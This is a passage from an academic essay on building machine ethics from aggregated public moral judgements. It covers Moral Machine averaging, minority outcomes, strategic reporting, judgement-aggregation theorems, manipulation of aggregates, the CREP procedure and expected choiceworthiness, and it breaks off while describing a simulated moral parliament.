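Savulescu and colleagues say that designers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is. Paulo and colleagues say that when a majority wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, "we need to be able to dismiss their preferences somehow". But to screen out prejudice, a designer must know which preferences are prejudices, and that is a moral question. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes the same point about language models, where calling a pattern biased assumes some standard of how people ought to be treated.

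A purely procedural filter doesn't avoid this problem. Researchers could discard answers that change when they reword the question, or that depend on false beliefs, but the answers of consistent and well-informed bigots would remain. Neuman suggests asking whether a decision remains defensible when the identities and relative numbers of the affected groups change, which would catch many bigots. But this test assumes that identity shouldn't matter, so it already relies on the principle of equal treatment.

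Designers can use ethics to screen survey answers without letting it decide everything. Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists all reject counting a preference for one's own race, even if they disagree about when a car should swerve. Designers can screen the answers using the principles these theories share, and use the survey to inform the rest. CREP, a procedure proposed by Savulescu and colleagues, begins with this kind of screening.

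Ethical theories may agree on little, however. For example, a utilitarian can favour the young because they have more years of life to lose, while a Kantian may object that this treats an old person as worth less. Whether to discard the public's preference for the young therefore depends on which theory one accepts. The filter is safest where the answer was already obvious, so it can give only limited guidance.

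### Public judgement as evidence

Critics of the majority can't dismiss judgements about cases altogether, because their own moral theories rest partly on such judgements. The political philosopher David Miller, whom Paulo and colleagues cite, goes further, holding that a theory of justice must be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice.

Critics of the majority may also share the errors of their time. Aristotle was a more careful thinker than most of his neighbours and still defended slavery. Majorities are sometimes wrong, but that doesn't show that they are usually wrong, or that any particular expert is right more often.

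The argument from slavery itself seems to rely on majority opinion, because it persuades only readers who already agree that slavery was wrong, as nearly everyone now does. A critic can answer that we know this from the reasons, such as what slavery did to the enslaved, and that the number of people who agree adds little. That seems right about slavery, but it is less convincing about a new technology, where nobody has had long to work out the reasons and a widely shared reaction may be one of the few guides available.

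The most defensible position is that a moral average can be evidence of what is right without being what makes it right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the general distinction between a standard of rightness and a procedure for making decisions, and treat people's stated preferences as information about what we care about. Other evidence can outweigh this information. Suppose that majorities are right about 70% of the time on some kind of question, and that we had no view before the survey. The odds that the majority is right are then 7 to 3. Now suppose we find an argument against the majority's view that is four times as likely to come up if the majority is wrong as if it is right. The odds become 7 to 12, or about a 37% chance that the majority is right, so it is probably wrong. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rate for moral questions, but a designer who treats the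 survey as the standard of rightness would have no reason to consider the argument.

### Norms negotiated for a machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each machine follow norms suited to its social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's combined. Everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on the norms. A good assistant, for example, doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and refuses requests to harm others.

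Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works partly like this. An annotator who marks a response as harmful is judging it against a standard of harmlessness, and may personally have enjoyed it. Averaging such judgements can go badly wrong if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination. They suggest choosing annotators from the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know most about it, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly when annotators disagree sharply.

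Their other example is a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Most users may say they would enjoy it. Copyright holders could still have a veto because, on a contractualist view, they can reasonably reject a rule that ignores their claims. As with Jones in the transmitter room, the size of the majority doesn't matter.

Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists might negotiate what counts as good driving for a self-driving car. A homeless pedestrian could reasonably reject a rule that spares people of high status. A rule to brake and stay in the lane also leaves somebody worse off in a given crash, but it doesn't single anyone out beforehand. People who disagree about moral theory might well agree on such a rule. A chatbot or a hospital robot could have different rules, which is an advantage over looking for one moral average to govern every machine.

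The people affected by an agreement can't all negotiate on equal terms. Future people can't take part at all, and a carmaker can afford better negotiators than a cycling association. Roles are also vague, since the same chatbot may serve as both a tutor and a confidant. More seriously, actual agreements can be as wrong as majorities. Slave traders agreed on professional norms among everyone they thought had a stake, which excluded the people they enslaved.

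One could require norms that nobody could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone has actually agreed to them. This rules out the slave traders' norms, but somebody must then decide which objections are reasonable, and that takes moral theory again. Real negotiation avoids leaving that decision to a philosopher, but it may end in deadlock. If each group has a veto and they can't agree, cars will keep following whatever rule the manufacturer has already installed, so the manufacturer has little reason to seek a quick agreement.

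## What does averaging do to minorities and to consistency?

A minority with a decent view can still lose out when designers average everyone's views. Suppose 70% of people think a self-driving car should save as many lives as possible, and 30% think it should put the young first. A filter for prejudice would keep both views, since neither is an obvious prejudice, but the car still needs one rule. Feffer and colleagues worked out how often the smaller group gets its way when designers average people's preference vectors.

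### How often the minority wins

Their simplest model has two features, so each preference vector is an arrow on a flat page. Every arrow has length 1. Everyone in the majority has the same arrow, and everyone in the minority has another, at an angle t to the first. The minority's share of the population is a. If the majority's arrow is (1, 0), the minority's is (cos t, sin t), and the mean is

(1 − a) × (1, 0) + a × (cos t, sin t) = (1 − a + a cos t, a sin t).

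The angle f between this mean and the majority's arrow therefore satisfies

tan f = a sin t / (1 − a + a cos t).

A dilemma is also an arrow, the difference between the features of its two options. A person prefers the first option if the dilemma's arrow lies within 90° of their own. Turning a person's arrow by t degrees changes their answer in two wedges of dilemmas, each t degrees wide. If dilemmas point in all directions equally often, the two groups disagree on 2t/360, or t/180, of them. By the same reasoning, the car disagrees with the majority on f/180 of them. The mean lies between the two groups' arrows, so whenever the car goes against the majority it sides with the minority. The minority's share of the contested cases is then

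(f/180) / (t/180) = f / t.

For a minority of 30% at right angles to the majority, tan f is 0.3/0.7, so f is 23.2° and the share is 26%. If the same minority is at 150° to the majority, f is 18.8° and the share falls to 12.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

| Angle between groups | Dilemmas they disagree on | Share won by a 10% minority | Share won by a 30% minority | Share won by a 45% minority |
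|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 44.9% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 43.7% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 36.4% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when the groups disagree about most things. For a 30% minority, f peaks when the angle between its values and the majority's is about 115°. Beyond that angle, the minority has less effect on the car's decisions than a more moderate minority of the same size would.

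Averaging is fairer to the minority than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, in which the minority would lose every contested case. With averaging, the minority can win the cases it cares about most. A 30% minority wins a case when 0.3 times its difference in scores is larger than 0.7 times the majority's, which means it must feel more than 7/3 times as strongly as the majority does. But this defence depends on giving every arrow the same length, which assumes that everybody cares equally about morality overall.

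The percentages are not forecasts for real cars, because real groups contain many different views and real dilemmas don't point in all directions equally often. Feffer and colleagues made each group uniform to keep the mathematics simple, and they expect the problem to persist in more realistic populations. The formula also holds for more than two features, including the 23 in the Moral Machine system, provided the dilemmas are still evenly spread.

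### Strategic reporting

The discussion so far assumes that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the survey as a game in which each group can report any arrow of length 1 and wants the mean to be as close as possible to its true arrow.

Suppose a 70% majority cares only about the number of lives and a 30% minority cares only about youth, so their weights on lives and youth are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The majority can report roughly (0.90, −0.43) instead, as if it wanted the car to save older people. The average weight on youth is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero. That leaves only the number of lives to count, as the majority wanted, and the majority wins every case where the two groups disagree.

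The minority has no good reply. Whatever it reports, it can pull the mean away from the majority's reported arrow by at most

arcsin(a / (1 − a)),

which is 25.4° for a minority of 30%. The majority has shifted its report by exactly that much in the other direction, so the minority's best effort only brings the mean back to the majority's true position.

Neither group can now gain by changing its report, a situation game theorists call a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues proved that the game has one exactly when t is less than 180° − arcsin(a / (1 − a)), and that the majority then wins every contested case. The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 125° for a 45% minority. Beyond the limit, one of the groups can always do better by changing its report.

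Visitors to the Moral Machine can't report an arrow directly, so to misreport one they would have to answer dilemmas as though they held views they don't hold. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people could do this without conspiring if they knew the direction of the mean and the size of each group. That seems to overestimate how much effort voters would make, and organised interest groups are again the more plausible threat.

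### Majorities that contradict themselves

Combining judgements can also produce a set of views that no careful person would hold. Suppose a car must either hit a motorcyclist who has been weaving through traffic or endanger someone else. Three judges consider two premises and the conclusion that follows from them.

| | The rider took the risk | Whoever takes a risk should bear it | The rider should bear it |
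|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, because the two judges who accept the first premise are not the same two who accept the second. If each judge decided on each premise by tossing a coin, and accepted the conclusion only if they had accepted both, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time.

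List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has a two-to-one majority, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

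List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two basic propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgements are complete (they accept either a proposition or its negation), consistent and deductively closed, which means that they accept whatever follows from what they already accept. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee the same three properties for the group's judgements while meeting these conditions:

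- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on people's judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Systematicity is the most natural condition to give up. The group can vote on the premises and then accept whatever follows from them. The three judges would then conclude that the rider should bear the risk. But in the pay example this procedure imposes a sacrifice that everyone opposes, and people may disagree about which propositions are the premises. The group could instead vote only on the conclusion, which is roughly what the Moral Machine does. This avoids the contradiction because people never give their reasons, but it also means nobody can check whether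 the group's verdicts fit any principle it would accept.

A higher voting threshold can keep a group's judgements consistent, but it can also leave the group without a view. List and Pettit report that if people vote on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, the group stays consistent if it accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With three propositions, this means more than two thirds, so the three judges would have to be unanimous. They would reach no view on any of the three questions, even though the car would still have to steer.

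Majority voting gives consistent judgements if the members of an odd-numbered group can stand in one line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, who is consistent. Discussion might bring a group closer to this arrangement, but nothing guarantees it. The remaining option is to appoint someone whose judgements decide, which means giving up on averaging.

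### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier proved a similar theorem about rankings. Suppose three people rank braking, swerving left and swerving right:

- The first ranks braking above left and left above right.
- The second ranks left above right and right above braking.
- The third ranks right above braking and braking above left.

Two of the three prefer braking to going left, two prefer going left to going right, and two prefer going right to braking. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the car takes, a majority would have preferred another.

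Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few modest conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes four of them. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle any coherent individual preferences. Weak Pareto requires it to rank one option above another if everyone does. Non-dictatorship means that no single person's strict preferences always determine the collective ranking. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow also required the collective ranking to be an ordering, which rules out cycles.

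The Borda count violates independence. In the earlier five-person example, B beat A only because C was also on the list. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but can produce a cycle.

The theorem doesn't apply to a mean of numerical ratings, because ratings contain more information than rankings. The mean never produces a cycle, it places one option above another whenever everyone does, and its comparison of two options depends only on the ratings of those two. But any mean assumes that people's ratings share a common scale, and averaging preference vectors requires the same assumption.

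### When both theories lose

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) found a different failure of weak Pareto. They study machines that combine the verdicts of several moral theories, weighting each theory by, for example, how many people support it. They argue that these weights should depend on the situation. A small robot with little computing power, for instance, can apply a simple rule reliably but predicts distant consequences poorly, so it should give less weight to theories that rely on such predictions.

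In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The country is under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Two-level utilitarianism uses rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. A rule about saving lives gives the right room 3, but the calculation gives the left room 4. The left room therefore scores one point higher under both theories.

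The first theory starts with a weight of 0.6 and the second with 0.4. The robot multiplies each weight by a reliability factor, which is 0.1 for every judgement that depends on its unreliable predictions and 1 for the simple rule about the right room. It then rescales the weights for each room so that they add up to 1.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: weight before rescaling | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
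| Two-level utilitarianism: weight before rescaling | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Weights after rescaling | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Combined score | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 | 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. If the weights had been the same for both rooms, the left room would have won by exactly one point, whatever the weights were.

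Szabo and Modgil proved that the same thing can happen with any method that meets two conditions. First, if one theory's score for option A is higher than another theory's score for option B, some choice of weights puts A ahead of B. Second, the context can change the starting weights into any others, separately for each option. Weighted averaging meets the first condition, as do many other methods, and multiplying by reliability factors meets the second. The theorem therefore applies to methods that adjust for context option by option. A method that keeps the same weights in every context avoids this failure.

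Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The usual example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but, in the simplified version of the story, a higher one in every department. Suppose one department admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and another admits 20% of women and 10% of men. If 20 women apply to the first department and 80 to the second, 32 get in. If 80 men apply to the first and 20 to the second, 58 get in. Women do worse overall because more of them applied to the harder department. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments, and the rooms correspond to women and men.

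They conclude that the violation shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and is not a fault. The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. To find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, one should look within each department, since the overall rate also reflects where people chose to apply. By analogy, the robot should follow the two theories, which agree.

The example also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for the scores. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, it gives the left room 1 and the right room 0. The gap is still one point, but the combined scores are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. Admission rates have a real zero, but the zero of a moral theory's scale may mean nothing. If the robot can't tell whether the insulin will matter, a better remedy is to lower the left room's score under each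 theory. The theories might then rank the rooms differently, leaving no unanimous ranking to override.

### Manipulating the electorate

People can manipulate an average without lying in a survey. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the aggregate towards what the person acting wants. The action can target standing (whose values are counted), measurement (how those values are identified) or aggregation (how they are combined).

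The designers can manipulate the result most easily. Several rules are usually defensible, so they can try each one and keep whichever gives the answer they wanted. They can write loaded questions or leave out an option. They can also divide people into groups, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts. Suppose 6 out of 15 people favour a policy, and the designers split the 15 into three groups of five, with three supporters in each of the first two and none in the third. The policy wins two groups to one, although only 40% of people support it.

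Outsiders can change the result without changing the averaging rule, by altering the population or its opinions. They can spread disinformation or frighten people away from voting. Baum's starkest example is a machine that follows the values of everyone alive, which gives a ruthless government a reason to kill people who disagree. Past genocides have already skewed such an average. Indigenous peoples would otherwise be a larger share of humanity, and Baum says they tend to value nature and future generations more highly than other populations do. Averaging the values of people alive today therefore preserves some of the influence that past conquerors gained by killing.

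Baum thinks some such influence is good, such as ethics teaching, which changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who could vote. Telling good influence from bad requires a standard other than the average, because the average is what people are trying to influence. A rule that counts all living adults equally gives no grounds for objecting to murder, since it doesn't count the dead. Baum suggests a hybrid in which a machine mainly promotes well-being and follows public values wherever that would reduce well-being only slightly.

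The scenario of a murderous government assumes far more powerful machines, and Baum wrote that systems built to follow society's values were still mostly research projects. But a company could already ask loaded questions or choose an aggregation rule that favours the result it wants. Both would be much harder to get away with if the company published its questions and rule before collecting any answers.

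### What the repairs give up

If designers take the median of each weight separately, no individual can gain by exaggerating or lying, although Feffer and colleagues note that a group acting together still can. In their two-group model, this median is the majority's arrow, so a 30% minority goes from winning 26% or 12.5% of contested cases to winning none. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's arrows, also leaves the minority with no wins, and it doesn't reliably prevent strategic answers.

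A proportional rule would aim to give a 30% minority 30% of the contested cases. In the two-group model, designers could do this by raising the minority's weight from 0.30 to about 0.34 when the groups are at right angles, and to about 0.42 when they are 150° apart. But each member of the minority then counts for more than each member of the majority, and the extra weight grows with disagreement, which rewards a group for sounding extreme. The designers also have to decide who belongs to which group. And a minority that wants the car to spare people of its own race would also be entitled to its share of the contested cases.

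A lottery can give minorities proportional influence without unequal weights. Under random dictatorship, the designers draw one person at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority then has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only if that person is drawn. Feffer and colleagues report the standard complaint that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody else. With cars, a single draw for the whole fleet could subject every pedestrian to one person's eccentric preferences, while a new draw for each emergency would treat identical cases differently. The minority would also win cases at random rather than the ones it cares about most.

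Some other lotteries do not help minorities. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, the unbeaten mixes of options that Nash learning searches for. In the cycle of braking, left and right, each option gets a one-third chance, which is a fair way to treat three equally strong claims. But when the majority has a clear favourite, the lottery always picks it, and 30% of the population again wins nothing.

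Chatbots can avoid some of these choices by using a separate reward model for each cluster of annotators, grouped by demographics or by the pattern of their choices. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method without clusters, which fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed split. If 70% of people prefer one response, about 70% of the models score that response higher. The chatbot can then look for a statement that most people could accept, or pick one of the models at random each time.

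Averaging each cluster separately gives up a shared standard, and every cluster can still contain a minority. Cars with a separate setting for each country could follow both Eastern and Southern majorities, but people who disagree with their own country's majority would be no better off. A pedestrian who crossed the border would also be subject to a rule that nobody had asked them about.

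## How can an aggregate be checked against ethical theories?

An average of people's moral judgements can be morally wrong, whether designers compute one for everyone or a separate one for each group. One way to look for mistakes is to compare the average with ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure for this, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), adapted from a method philosophers use on their own beliefs.

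### Reflective equilibrium

Suppose someone believes that we should always save the greater number. They imagine a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for the organs, and they judge that this would be wrong. The principle and the judgement conflict, so one of them has to change. They might restrict the principle to cases where nobody uses a person as a means, or they might accept that the surgeon should kill the visitor. They continue until their principles and judgements about cases fit together, a state that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as standard practice in moral philosophy, even among people who don't use the name.

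Rawls wanted to start from considered judgements rather than gut reactions, made by people who are impartial, know the facts, understand the interests at stake and try hard to overcome their own prejudices. Few visitors to a survey website would meet these conditions. People who start from different judgements can also reach different equilibria, which is a bigger problem for a government than for a philosopher because a government needs one policy.

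### The steps of CREP

CREP replaces the philosopher's own judgements with the public's. It has five steps:

1. Researchers collect judgements through surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries.
2. They screen the answers. They discard judgements that depend on a question's wording or order, or on a person's passing mood, and they check that respondents understood the questions, had time to think and represent the whole population.
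3. Deliberators compare what is left with several ethical theories, and with narrower principles and professional guidelines.
4. They discuss how the theories apply to the technology and what to do about conflicts. They may be policymakers, lawyers, scientists, ethicists or members of the public.
5. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues say the screening should also take account of what people do. They cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to seek a diagnosis. But taking account of behaviour is still sensible. Researchers could measure the difference between what people say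 and what they do in a small virtual-reality study, then use it to correct a large survey.

CREP's deliberators take utilitarianism and its rivals as they are, rather than revising them as in Rawls's method, and count how many support a given public preference. If several do, people who disagree about moral theory can all accept the resulting policy, each for their own reasons. The count is also a hedge against moral uncertainty (not knowing which theory is correct). If most reasonable theories reject a preference, the deliberators should dismiss it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject.

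### Four preferences and three theories

They tried the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine and a fourth, for sparing people without disabilities, which the website didn't measure. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Preference | Public | Utilitarianism | Kantian ethics | Contractualism | CREP's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives | Strongly for | For, because more well-being survives | Against | For, because anyone's chance of survival is higher | Strong claim to shape policy |
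| Sparing the young | For | For, because they have more life ahead | Against | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Unsettled; perhaps only large gaps should count |
| Sparing women | Weakly for | Against, because sex makes no reliable difference to well-being | Against | Against, because anyone would want an equal chance | Reject |
| Sparing the non-disabled | For | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Against | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Unsettled; needs better data |

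The contractualism here is a simplified version of Rawls's, in which people choose a rule without knowing whether they will be passengers or pedestrians. The Kantian column follows a German ethics commission that prohibited distinctions based on personal features. This approach can mean giving everyone an equal chance of survival, for example by tossing a coin, or never steering into a bystander who wasn't already in danger. Savulescu and colleagues don't claim these are the only ways to apply Kantian ideas to cars.

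Utilitarians have less reason to reject the preference for sparing women than the table suggests, although that row looks like CREP's clearest success. In nearly every country women live longer than men on average, so a utilitarian who spares the young because they have more years ahead has the same kind of reason, though a much weaker one, to spare a woman rather than a man of the same age. Most utilitarians would probably reply that the resentment such a rule would cause outweighs a few extra years of life. That may be right, but the same objection could apply to a rule that favours the young.

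### The Intensive Care Lifeboat study

The evidence on disability comes from *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), an online survey of 109 people, most of them Americans. Participants imagined a hospital with one free intensive-care bed and two critically ill newborns. They could admit the infant with the better outlook, admit the other one, or toss a coin. The infants differed in one respect at a time, such as chance of survival or severity of a future disability.

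When one infant had a 60% chance of survival and the other 20%, 93% of participants chose the one with the better chance. When the chances were 51% and 49%, only 52.7% did. Two thirds wanted to toss a coin between an infant who would live for 40 years and one who would live for 41. Most people chose the less disabled infant even when the disability was mild, and the size of the difference in disability had no significant effect.

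The last question was whether to send the only lifeboat to one drowning person or to five. The philosopher John Taurek had argued in 1977 for tossing a coin, the strict egalitarian's answer. Savulescu and colleagues report from the study's data file that 107 of 109 participants would save the five, while Arora and colleagues report 88 of 90 in their article. Both come to 98%, and in both counts the other two participants chose the coin.

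Savulescu and colleagues use the results on lifespan to suggest how a car should treat age. If the choice is between a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old, perhaps it should save the child, but between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old perhaps it should toss a coin. This goes beyond the evidence, because Arora and colleagues studied newborns partly to set age aside. Their infants differed in how long they would live, not in how long they had already lived, which some people think is the important difference. According to John Harris's "fair innings" argument, which Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, credits as the first of its kind, resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable length of life, originally set at about 70 years. On a natural reading, this favours a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but not over a 40-year-old,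 since neither the 10-year-old nor the 40-year-old has had a fair innings yet.

### Who chooses the theories?

Adding the fair innings argument would change the table, so CREP's conclusions depend on who draws up the list. Savulescu and colleagues consider using the principles most popular with the public, but prefer theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. They would also give some weight to popularity, because a policy based on a theory hardly anyone believes would lack legitimacy.

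Choosing the theories doesn't settle which version of each to use. Arora and colleagues describe two accounts of what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Peter Singer and his co-authors think that a rational person would assume an equal chance of being either patient and would maximise their own chance of survival. With infants who have a 60% and a 20% chance, always treating the stronger one gives this person a survival chance of

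½ × 0.6 = 30%,

while tossing a coin gives

½ × (½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2) = 20%.

Harris thinks people behind the veil would be cautious and want to avoid ending up as the patient with no hope. Harris therefore favours tossing a coin, which gives the weaker infant a 10% chance, over always treating the stronger infant, which gives the weaker one no chance.

The same reasoning applies to the lifeboat. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people survives five times out of six if the boat always goes to the larger group, and only half the time if a coin decides. But a cautious person may worry most about being the one who is alone, and so would choose the coin. If the deliberators adopted this version of contractualism, two of the three theories in the table would oppose saving more lives. CREP's rule about preferences that most theories reject would then count against a view that 98% of participants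 hold.

Arora and colleagues repeated two of their questions behind a veil of ignorance, asking people to choose a policy without knowing which infant would be their own child. The answers hardly changed. For example, 89% chose the infant with a 60% chance of survival, compared with 93% without the veil. This fits Singer's prediction, but it is awkward support for a method that is supposed to check public opinion. If deliberators use survey answers to decide what contractualism implies, they are partly checking public opinion against itself.

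It also suggests that two of the theories are not very independent of each other. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the people involved, and wants the best result for themselves, will usually choose what a utilitarian would choose. Savulescu and colleagues mention a psychological study that found this pattern. Agreement between utilitarians and contractualists of Singer's kind is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two theories that were more likely to disagree.

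When the theories conflict, Savulescu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to theories that capture the public's views. This risks counting the same opinions twice. Utilitarianism would gain weight because the public wants to save more lives, and that preference would then gain support because utilitarians agree with it.

### Does screening decide the outcome in advance?

Like any filter for prejudice, CREP's screening relies on some moral assumptions. Savulescu and colleagues think this does no harm if screeners use only moral claims that nobody seriously disputes. For instance, screeners could discard an answer that depends solely on a person's skin colour.

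Some people regard most disabilities as a disadvantage, while others regard them as a difference that is bad mainly because of how society treats disabled people. Screeners who hold the second view could discard the public's preference as a prejudice before the deliberators saw it, while those who hold the first would pass it on, and it might then gain some support from utilitarians. Savulescu and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the result in that row of the table depends mostly on which one is chosen.

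Screening can also be too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine's results fairly robust, partly because people gave similar answers to written and illustrated versions. But none of the versions offered equal treatment as an option, so comparing them couldn't reveal the effect of leaving it out. When Bigman and Gray added that option, large majorities chose it for both age and gender. The entry for women in the public column should then be "against", and CREP wouldn't have had to override the public's view.

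*Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, 2026), the latest defence of CREP, compares it with a referendum, using the example of whether patients' responsibility for their own ill health should affect their treatment. A referendum gives only a coarse answer, while CREP can ask people for their reasons and what would change their minds. That is an advantage, but officials can't discard votes in a referendum after reading them. CREP would be easier to trust if its organisers published their screening rules and their list of theories before collecting answers. They may soon have the chance to do so in Singapore, which has a national research programme named after collective reflective equilibrium. According to Bauer (2026), Savulescu is one of the programme's leaders and AI is one of its four subjects.

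### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

CREP leaves conflicts between theories to discussion. A machine can't hold a discussion in the middle of an emergency, so some researchers have looked for a formula instead. One proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, and a credence is the probability that a theory is correct. For each act A, the machine calculates

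expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory i) × (choiceworthiness of A under theory i)

and chooses the act with the highest total.

Ethical theories are hard to combine because they don't all share a scale, and some only rank acts without scoring them. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) combines them in four steps. It first merges any theories that do share a scale. It then gives each act in a ranking a Borda score, here the number of acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Next, it divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that a theory doesn't gain influence just because its numbers are large. Finally, it multiplies each theory's scores by the credence in that theory and adds up the results for each act.

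Suppose a car can brake in its lane, swerve left or swerve right, and the expected deaths are 3, 1 and 2 respectively. A utilitarian theory scores each option by its expected deaths. A Kantian theory ranks braking first, because braking doesn't steer the car into bystanders, and treats the two swerves as equally bad. Each theory has a credence of 0.5.

| | Brake | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
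| Utilitarian score | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Divided by its standard deviation (0.82) | −3.67 | −1.22 | −2.45 |
| Kantian Borda score | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Divided by its standard deviation (1.41) | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −1.13 | −0.97 | −1.58 |

The car swerves left. If its credence in the utilitarian theory were below about 46%, it would brake.

Because the third step divides by the standard deviation, the table would be exactly the same if the figures were bruises instead of deaths, so the utilitarian theory has no more influence when lives are at stake. Kyle Bogosian, whose version of the method Takeshita and colleagues follow, avoids this problem by calculating the standard deviation over a broad, representative set of acts. Takeshita and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory way to choose such a set, so they used only the acts under consideration. When there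 are only two acts, every theory that prefers one of them then has the same gap between its scores, and the formula becomes a vote in which each theory is weighted by its credence.

To test the method, researchers trained three language models on parts of ETHICS, a public dataset of short moral scenarios. One model represented utilitarianism, one deontology and one virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. The researchers gave the theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for them. They then tested the models against ordinary people's judgements in another part of the dataset. The single models matched those judgements 71.5% to 77.1% of the time, and the three combined matched them 82.3% of the time.

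This improvement may have little to do with ethics. If three classifiers with these accuracies made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, whatever the subject. Agreement with common sense is also an odd target, since Takeshita and colleagues turned to theories because common sense may be wrong. The models also represent the theories only loosely. The utilitarian one, for instance, was trained on judgements about the well-being of one person in each scenario instead of everyone affected.

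In a second test, three doctoral students in philosophy compared the combined model with Delphi. They agreed with 14 of the combined model's 16 verdicts and 13 of Delphi's, a difference too small to show which is better. Neither test included moral dilemmas, where the theories would have conflicted most. The students thought neither system would help an expert, and two of the three thought the same about non-experts, because the systems gave no reasons for their verdicts.

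### A parliament of moral principles

The credences can also come from the public. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, built a simulated "moral parliament", in which each principle has delegates in proportion to its support. They used the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine visitors who had completed all 13 dilemmas. Six principles had delegates:

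- save as many sentient beings as possible, including animals;
- save as many humans as possible;
- save as many years of human life as possible;
- sacrifice the passengers before involving pedestrians;
- do the same, but stay on course if sacrificing the passengers isn't possible;
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

For each visitor, the researchers calculated what percentage of choices clearly fitted each principle. They averaged these scores over all visitors and divided the 100 seats of a parliament among the principles in proportion. The delegates then voted on the dilemmas using three methods. Under Borda voting, each delegate gave an option 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 when their principle favoured neither side. The other two methods were a majority vote and "my favourite theory", which lets the largest group of delegates decide alone.

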